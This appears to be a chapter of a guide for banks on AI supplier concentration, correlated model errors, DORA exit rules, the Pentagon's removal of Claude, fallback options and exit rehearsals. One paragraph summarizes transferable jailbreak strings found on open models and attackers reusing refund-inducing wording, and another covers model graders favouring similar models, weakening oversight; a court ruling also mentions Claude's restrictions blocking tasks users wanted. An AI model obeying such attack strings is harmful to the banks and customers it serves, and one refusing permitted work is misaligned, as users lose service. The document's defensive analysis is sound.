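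Language models have a lot in common because their developers train them on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them with different architectures.

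*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, which adjusts for the agreement expected between two accurate models. Mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Models grading other models' answers also gave higher scores to those that resembled them. Both studies predate today's models and relied mostly on test questions rather than tasks like complaint handling, so a deployer can rely more on the direction of the finding than on the exact numbers.

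Correlated errors matter to a bank that uses one model to check another. Suppose the first model mishandles 2% of complaints, or 800 a month, and the checking model also errs 2% of the time. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss 16 of the 800. If the checker makes the same mistake on half of them, it misses 400, and the bank's records show two approvals for each of those wrong decisions.

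The bank can measure this overlap on the closed complaints it already uses for testing. The 200 difficult cases are best, because models make too few errors on ordinary ones. If one model gets 30 of them wrong and the other 24, we would expect them to share about four errors by chance (30 × 24 ÷ 200). If they shared 15, the second model would be a poor check on the first, even if it came from another company. Staff should then read those 15 cases. If the cases have a common feature, such as a particular kind of card dispute, the bank could send similar ones straight to a person.

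Researchers call the reliance of many organizations on the same system algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers choosing from the same candidates. If each employer makes its own ranking, the one that chooses second may spot a good candidate whom the first overlooked, but if both use the same algorithm, the second employer's ranking has the same errors as the first's. The paper proves that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse hires overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than either employer's own judgment and each employer is right to adopt it given what the other is doing.

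In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups and colleagues used 11 datasets to compare commercial services that classify text, images and speech. They found that some people got a wrong result from every service. When one service improved, most of the benefit went to people whom another service already classified correctly.

Banks could cause the same kind of harm. For example, if one bank's model misreads a borrower's application, the next bank may give the same answer if it uses the same model, and the borrower will probably conclude that the answer is right. The borrower normally can't take a complaint to another bank but can appeal. If the employee who hears the appeal asks an assistant built on the same model for a summary, the borrower may not get an independent review.

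Two products that share a model don't necessarily share all its errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made systems' outcomes more uniform, while the effect of sharing a foundation model was mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. Two agents that handle complaints could well differ if they have different instructions and tools. Counting products by model may therefore overstate the overlap in their decisions, but not in their outages, because both agents stop when the model does.

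Attackers can exploit shared weaknesses too. Someone who finds wording that gets one bank's agent to pay refunds will surely try it on other banks. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used small open models to find strings of text that made the models answer harmful requests, then tried the same strings on commercial models not used in the search. The strings worked in 66% of attempts on Google's PaLM 2 but in only 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Both providers have since replaced these models, but the gap suggests that using a different provider sometimes gives real protection.

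### Whether more suppliers are safer

A few strong suppliers may be safer than many weak ones, but when one fails, many customers are affected at once. If 100 banks each run their own computers, which are down 2% of the time, and all move to one cloud company that is down 0.5% of the time, each bank's downtime falls from about 175 hours a year to 44. Before the move, half the banks would almost never have been down at the same time, but afterward all 100 are down together for those 44 hours. The move is sensible for each bank, but it creates a risk to the sector that no individual bank has much reason to reduce.

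Carolina Asensio, Antoine Bouveret and Alexander Harris analyzed this trade-off in a 2022 working paper for ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator. In their model, cloud companies had to be much more reliable than the firms they served to make the system as a whole safer. If only outages of several hours do serious damage, cloud companies help more by recovering faster than by failing less often. A backup provider greatly reduced the systemic risk, but authorities might have to require one because most of the benefit goes to others.

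That conclusion probably applies to model providers too, but adding a second model differs from adding a second cloud. A firm can copy its software to another cloud and expect the same results, while another model is a different product. If the second model handles complaints less well, the bank is better protected against losing a provider but makes more errors.

For the example bank, the extra errors and review work depend on how it uses the second model. Suppose the second model mishandles 3% of complaints and the main model 2%. If the second model takes over only during 88 hours of outages a year, it handles about 4,800 complaints and makes about 50 more errors than the main model would have. If the bank splits its complaints equally between the two all year, the second model handles 240,000 and makes 2,400 more errors. The bank would also have to spend roughly another 100 hours a month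 reviewing a separate sample of the second model's live decisions. Keeping the second model in reserve avoids most of these errors and much of the review work, though the bank has to test it regularly.

Adding a second supplier means another company holds customer data, needs its own contract and can suffer its own breach. If the software that switches between the two models fails, it can cut off access to both. US regulators are asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, according to Anand and colleagues, so a bank that diversifies by downloading Qwen or DeepSeek should be ready to explain the choice.

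A bank probably shouldn't buy a second supplier for its meeting summarizer, but it should for its complaints agent, mainly because of the risk of a long suspension. A second model from the same provider is the cheapest fallback, and would have been enough during the suspension of Fable 5, when Anthropic's other models kept running. It wouldn't help if the whole provider failed or cut the bank off. A model from another US company would cover those cases, but a US government order could still affect it. The bank's Irish subsidiary might therefore want a European model, or downloaded weights on its own computers, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

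The bank should also ask who else plans to use its backup provider. If 200 banks share a primary provider and name the same backup, they will all move their work to the backup within an hour of the primary failing, and it may not have enough spare capacity. Each bank's plan could look sound by itself, and an authority that compared all 200 would be the first to see the problem.

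## Planning and carrying out an exit

A backup model covers an outage, but if the supplier stops service permanently or the bank decides to leave, the bank has to move the work to another supplier, bring it in-house or stop doing it. An exit plan sets out how the bank would do this, and it is of little use until the bank has tested it.

### What the texts ask for

In their 2023 guidance, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC discuss termination fairly briefly. They suggest that a bank consider which other suppliers could do the work, how long a move would take, what it would cost, and how to handle leftover data and system connections. They also mention jointly owned intellectual property, which matters more for an AI agent than for a payroll service. If the example bank's reviewers have spent a year correcting the agent's decisions, a replacement could learn a lot from those corrections, so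 the contract should state that the bank owns them.

The agencies also suggest contract terms for leaving, including enough notice for an orderly move, the return or destruction of the bank's data, a clear split of the costs, and a right to leave without penalty if the bank's main regulator formally tells it to.

DORA is stricter. Article 28(7) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022) lists four situations in which a bank must be able to end an ICT contract:

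- The supplier has significantly breached the law or the contract.
- Monitoring has found changes that could alter how the service performs.
- The supplier has proven weaknesses in managing its ICT risks.
- The arrangement stops the supervisor from supervising the bank effectively.

A new model version that makes the agent less accurate would probably fall under the second.

For critical or important functions, Article 28(8) also requires an exit strategy. The bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, falling short of its legal duties, or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients. It has to document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773 requires a separate plan for each such contract, with a timetable that fits the contract's termination terms, so a plan that takes six months won't work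 if the software company can end the contract on 30 days' notice.

The quality condition is hard to meet with a foundation model. A second model with an error rate one percentage point higher would harm 400 more of the example bank's customers a month. A supervisor would probably accept that for a few weeks in an emergency, but the bank would find it harder to defend as a permanent arrangement.

Article 30(3)(f) of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires the contract to set a "mandatory adequate transition period", during which the software company keeps providing the service while the bank moves. The company can't do this with a particular model if the model provider has withdrawn it, so the bank should ask the company to continue the service on any model that has passed the bank's tests.

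The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also helps customers outside finance. Providers of cloud and online software services must let customers switch with no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days. From January 12, 2027, they can't charge for the switch. The Act probably covers the example bank's agent. In 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of the rules, so the bank's lawyers should check the current text.

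### Exits with and without warning

| Cause | Usual warning | Does the old service keep running? |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise at renewal | Months | Yes |
| Retirement of a model | 45 days to six months | Until the retirement date |
| Serious breach by the supplier | None, but the bank chooses when to leave | Yes, though the bank may not want to use it |
| Supplier's insolvency | Months of bad signs, then perhaps days | Only while someone keeps paying for it |
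| Legal order or suspension | Hours | No |

In a planned exit, the bank can run the old and new systems side by side and compare their decisions, but in a forced exit it has to rely on whatever it prepared earlier.

Being able to leave has some value for a bank even if it never does. Suppose the software company doubles its price to $1 a complaint, which costs the bank an extra $240,000 a year. If leaving would cost $500,000, the bank will probably pay, and the company can guess that. If the bank has already done half the preparation, its threat to leave is much more believable.

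To prepare for a supplier's insolvency, some customers use software escrow, in which an independent company holds a copy of the supplier's code and releases it if the supplier fails. For an AI agent, the deposit should include the instructions given to the model. The customer would also need its own account with a model provider, because the provider may close the supplier's account if the supplier stops paying its bills.

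### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The US Defense Department (the Department of War under the Trump administration) spent most of 2026 removing Claude from its systems. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By March 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The software company Palantir had also built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting.

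The dispute was about contract terms. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see directly how the department used the model. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26, and the next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

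On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and Anthropic received the notice by email the next day. On March 6, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and no later than 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical missions with no viable alternative. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify their compliance by the deadline, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

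The military kept using Claude in the meantime, including in the war with Iran. On March 17 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Maven used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude Code, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

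The deadline moved twice, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found from internal memos:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announces the ban and allows six months | August 27 |
| March 6 | Davies issues the first removal memo | September 2 |
| April 2 | Davies issues a nearly identical memo, which restarts the 180 days | September 29 |
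| May 21 | The Air Force issues its own order | |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory tells contractors to report their use by August 1 | September 1 for its contractors |

On September 10, 188 days after the first memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That is hard to reconcile with the BBC's sources, who said Claude was still in use inside Maven after the removal order, though Michael could be right if Maven switched in early summer. A month after Michael's remarks, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men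 had reasons to describe the move as painless, and neither gave any measurements.

Two courts reached opposite results. On August 27 the California court set aside one of the two designations, which Hegseth had made under section 3252, a procurement law. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The government had also backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its deployed models.

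On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a broader law from 2018. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive. Anthropic has no remote switch, but it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the judges thought the department couldn't be expected to stay on an old version forever. They also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deception, and that openly enforcing contract terms is neither.

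Because the two laws define risk differently, both rulings can stand, and the D.C. majority had "no quarrel" with how the California court read the narrower one. But the courts disagree about the Constitution. The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

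### What a private firm can learn from it

According to Breaking Defense, contractors can't easily tell which of their tools depend on Anthropic. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors 23 days to find out. A bank with an up-to-date list of its models would need far less time.

A bank leaving a provider should also decide at the start what counts as leaving, since the provider's model might power a product or might only have helped a programmer write it. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation didn't stop contractors from using Claude for other customers' work, or from using it under a general license to write software for a national security system. The bank will usually want to first replace the model that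 decides complaints, and can often leave the coding assistant until later.

Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because another company's model might have overtaken it. He was defending the ban, but the point is sound. According to Stan, the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He said people building applications choose among them.

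Other parts of the case don't apply to other organizations. The Pentagon ordered the exit itself, so it could extend the deadline by 33 days and keep using Claude until its replacements were ready. Customers of Fable 5 got no such period in June. Every rival also wants the Pentagon as a customer, and OpenAI announced a deal with it soon after its talks with Anthropic broke down. A regional bank might wait weeks for a sales call. But software on classified networks has to pass security reviews that can take many months, according to Scientific American, and a bank's own reviews should be quicker. The Pentagon's six or seven months is therefore a poor estimate of how long a bank would need.

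A bank's exit plan shouldn't depend on a lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the ban on Anthropic, and by the time the company won in California, the Pentagon had done most of the work of replacing it.

### What has to move

| Item | How portable it is | What to do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | The text moves easily, but a new model may respond to it differently | Keep a copy, with the reason for each rule |
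| Tool connections | Good if the bank owns its side of them | Give the agent access through the bank's own interface |
| Fine-tuned models | Usually can't leave a commercial provider | Keep the training examples |
| Embeddings | Useless with a different embedding model | Keep the original text |
| Complaint records and logs | Good if the contract specifies a usable format | Export them every month |
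| Test cases | Complete, if the bank holds them | Never store the only copy with a supplier |
| Staff habits | Slow to change | Train reviewers on the new model's typical mistakes |

The bank may not have the agent's prompts, because the software company wrote them and probably owns them. If the bank leaves that company, it can take its data and tests but may have to write new prompts. It should therefore write its refund policy in enough detail for a new vendor to work from. For example, the policy should say what an employee would do when a customer of twelve years disputes a $35 fee, not just "use judgment with long-standing customers."

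Tool connections have become easier to move. In 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, which OpenAI and Google later adopted. If the bank builds its account lookup and refund functions to that standard, most new agents should be able to use them with modest changes.

A fine-tuned model has had extra training on a customer's own examples. When the base model is commercial, the provider normally keeps the resulting weights, so a customer that leaves has to repeat the training elsewhere. A fine-tuned open-weight model can move with the customer if the license allows it.

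Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, which lets a computer find similar past complaints. Lists from different embedding models can't be compared, so the bank would have to convert all of its old complaints again with the new model. Two million complaints of 400 tokens each (the word fragments that models read) come to 800 million tokens. At 13 cents per million, the price of OpenAI's larger embedding model in 2024, the conversion would cost $104. Checking that searches still find the right complaints will take far more staff time than the conversion.

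Staff habits are easy to overlook when planning an exit. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, as Scientific American notes in its account of the Pentagon's transition. The example bank's reviewers may have learned to read joint account cases closely because the current agent gets them wrong. A new agent might handle joint accounts well but misread disputes about foreign currency, which the reviewers have learned to approve quickly.

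### What switching costs

Prompts written for one model can work badly on another. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing and punctuation, could shift one open model's accuracy on a task by as much as 76 percentage points. How well a format worked on one model only weakly predicted how well it worked on another. Today's models are much less sensitive to such changes, but a bank should still expect to rewrite and retest its prompts.

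The Pentagon's experience suggests that switching vendors need not reduce quality. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. But he was comparing newer models with an older one, so some of the improvement may have come from upgrading.

Losing a model's connections to other systems may hurt an organization more than losing the model itself. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, because the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform didn't let staff build agents or use AI in their inboxes. This is one person's estimate, and it doesn't measure the effect of removing Claude. But the example bank would have much the same problem if it replaced its agent with a good chatbot that couldn't look up accounts.

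The most expensive failures tend to come from moving a whole system at once. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers off computer systems it rented from Lloyds, its former owner. Up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their accounts, some for weeks. TSB put that year's cost at about £330 million, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million, partly for managing its outsourcing badly. A complaints agent is much smaller than a bank's account system, but the same mistakes are possible when replacing one. TSB moved everyone over one weekend, and it had tested the performance of only one of the new platform's two data centers.

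### Choosing a fallback

Keeping a second model provider ready within the same software is usually the best protection against losing a model. The bank can switch within hours, the tool connections stay in place, and staff keep the same screens. This requires regular testing and may lead to some extra errors. If the software company fails, however, the bank loses access to both models.

If the bank uses the same model through another cloud, it already knows how the model behaves, though it should still rerun its tests. This protects well against an outage at one cloud, but not against the provider withdrawing the model or a government banning it.

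An open-weight model on the bank's own computers is the only AI fallback that no supplier can switch off. It needs skilled staff and expensive chips. If a server with eight suitable chips rents for $20 an hour, running it continuously costs $14,400 a month, compared with the $2,000 that the software company now pays for the agent's model. The bank could rent the server only when needed, but many other firms may want the same chips that day. This option makes more sense for a bank that already runs its own models for other work.

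Manual work protects against every failure, including the software company's collapse, and customers get a person who can use judgment. But it needs people the bank no longer employs. The bank can stop less important uses, such as the meeting summarizer, without replacing them.

| Fallback | Outage at the provider | Ban on one model | Software company fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider in the same software | Works | Works | Doesn't help |
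| Same model through another cloud | Often works | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Open-weight model in-house | Works | Works | Works only if the bank also has its own agent software |
| Manual work | Works | Works | Works |

The example bank needs two of these: a second model inside the agent and a way to answer complaints by hand. Together they cover every column.

### How long the example bank can last

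The agent receives 40,000 complaints a month, or about 56 an hour. A three-hour outage delays about 170 complaints, and most customers won't notice. The bank should wait, because switching models in an emergency would probably cause more mistakes than the delay would.

In a long outage, with only the eight reviewers answering complaints, the backlog grows by 33,600 a month and reaches about 200,000 after six months.

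The legal deadlines determine how long this can go on. The staff handle 16% of the complaints that arrive. If they answer the oldest first, after T days they have answered only the complaints from the first 0.16 × T days, and the oldest unanswered one has waited 0.84 × T days.

- **US reports of unauthorized transfers.** The usual ten business days are about 14 calendar days, and the oldest complaint reaches that age on day 17 (14 ÷ 0.84 = 16.7).
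- **EU payment complaints.** The usual 15 business days are about 21 calendar days, which the oldest complaint reaches on day 25.

The bank has to be back at full capacity by day 16 at the latest, but it should aim to recover sooner. If it only kept up with new complaints from day 16 on, the queue would never shrink and every later customer would wait about 13 days. If it meets its 48-hour target, the wait is less than two days.

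Answering urgent complaints first gives the bank more time. If no more than 16% of complaints have a legal deadline, eight people can keep up with them indefinitely, although the rest will pile up. If 40% do, the bank needs 20 people for those complaints alone.

### Staffing the gap

The full workload takes 50 people, so the bank is 42 short. The call center's standby agreement described earlier would fill the gap in two days. Without such an agreement, the bank would have to hire. If 14 trained people started at the end of each of the first three weeks, the backlog would peak at about 15,700 complaints and the oldest would be about 12 days old, just inside the US limit. If the same 42 people arrived evenly over four weeks, the oldest complaint would be almost 15 days old and the bank would start missing deadlines.

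Six months of manual work by 42 people comes to 252 person-months. At $45 an hour and 160 hours a month, that costs about $1.8 million, compared with $120,000 for the agent. Letting the backlog build up wouldn't save anything, because clearing 200,000 complaints later would also take about 252 person-months.

In a forced exit, the eight reviewers will have to answer complaints, train the newcomers and judge the replacement agent's test results, all at the same time. The plan should take two of them off the queue from the first day to work on the replacement. The call center then has to supply 44 people.

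The bank can set out in advance what happens when:

| Time since the agent stopped | Backlog | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 170 | Waits |
| 4 hours | 220 | Has the software company switch to the second model, with staff approving every refund at first |
| 24 hours | 1,100 | If the switch has failed, calls in the standby staff and puts urgent complaints first |
| 48 hours | 2,200 | Should be answering at the normal rate again |
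| 5 days, if still short of staff | 5,600 | Decides whether the supplier is coming back, and starts replacing it if not |
| 16 days, if still short of staff | 17,900 | Has to be at full capacity to avoid missing legal deadlines |

### Replacing the software company

Switching models takes hours, but replacing the software company is a project of about six months:

| Weeks | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Run the bank's test cases through two shortlisted products |
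| 5–10 | Negotiate the contract and tell the EU supervisor about it |
| 9–14 | Connect the new agent to accounts and refunds, and review its security |
| 15–18 | Let it propose decisions on live complaints while staff or the old agent decide |
| 19–22 | Give it 10% of complaints, then half, with a low refund limit |
| 23–26 | Give it everything, then export the remaining records, close the old logins and get written confirmation that the old supplier has deleted the data |

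Given the 26 weeks, the bank should negotiate for both the transition period in its contract and the call center's commitment to last at least six months.

The bank could shorten a forced exit by doing the first 14 weeks of work now, which involves choosing a second software company, signing a contract that costs little until the bank uses it, and building the connection. The remaining 12 weeks of manual work would cost about $850,000, nearly $1 million less than an exit without this preparation. If the chance of a forced exit is 5% a year, the preparation is worth about $48,000 a year, plus whatever the bank gains in price negotiations. That might not pay for a second integration, but it would easily pay for keeping a shortlist and a draft contract up to date.

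### Rehearsing the exit

Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) includes a plan for each contract, a test log and steps for activating the plan. It is free and comes from a software vendor, so the bank should adapt it, check it against the law and put most of its effort into the tests.

The example bank could hold one rehearsal a year, in four parts.

The organization first asks the software company to block the main model at 9 am on an ordinary weekday and times how long the second model takes to start working. It then runs a sample of test cases to check that the second model is the one answering.

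On another day, the bank disables the agent's login and sends every new complaint to its own staff and the call center. It should do this at full volume, since a trial with 50 complaints wouldn't show whether 50 people can use the old screens at once. Paying 42 call center workers for eight hours at $45 an hour costs about $15,000. If that is too much to spend every year, the bank could run the full-volume test every second year and a two-hour version in the years between.

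In the third part, the bank asks the software company for a complete export of the bank's data, as if the contract had ended. Someone who doesn't work with the agent then loads the export into an empty database, picks 50 complaints at random and checks whether the letters, decisions and refunds are all there. Exports often lack attachments or use codes that only the supplier understands, and it's much better to find this out while the supplier is still available to help.

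Finally, the bank switches the agent back on. This step is easy to leave out of a rehearsal, but it can cause duplicate refunds. If a call center worker refunded a customer $40 at noon and the complaint is still open in the agent's queue that evening, the agent may pay another $40. On a day with 200 refunds, the bank could lose thousands of dollars. The payment system should therefore refuse a second refund on the same complaint number, whoever requests it, and the rehearsal should include a few deliberate attempts to get one.
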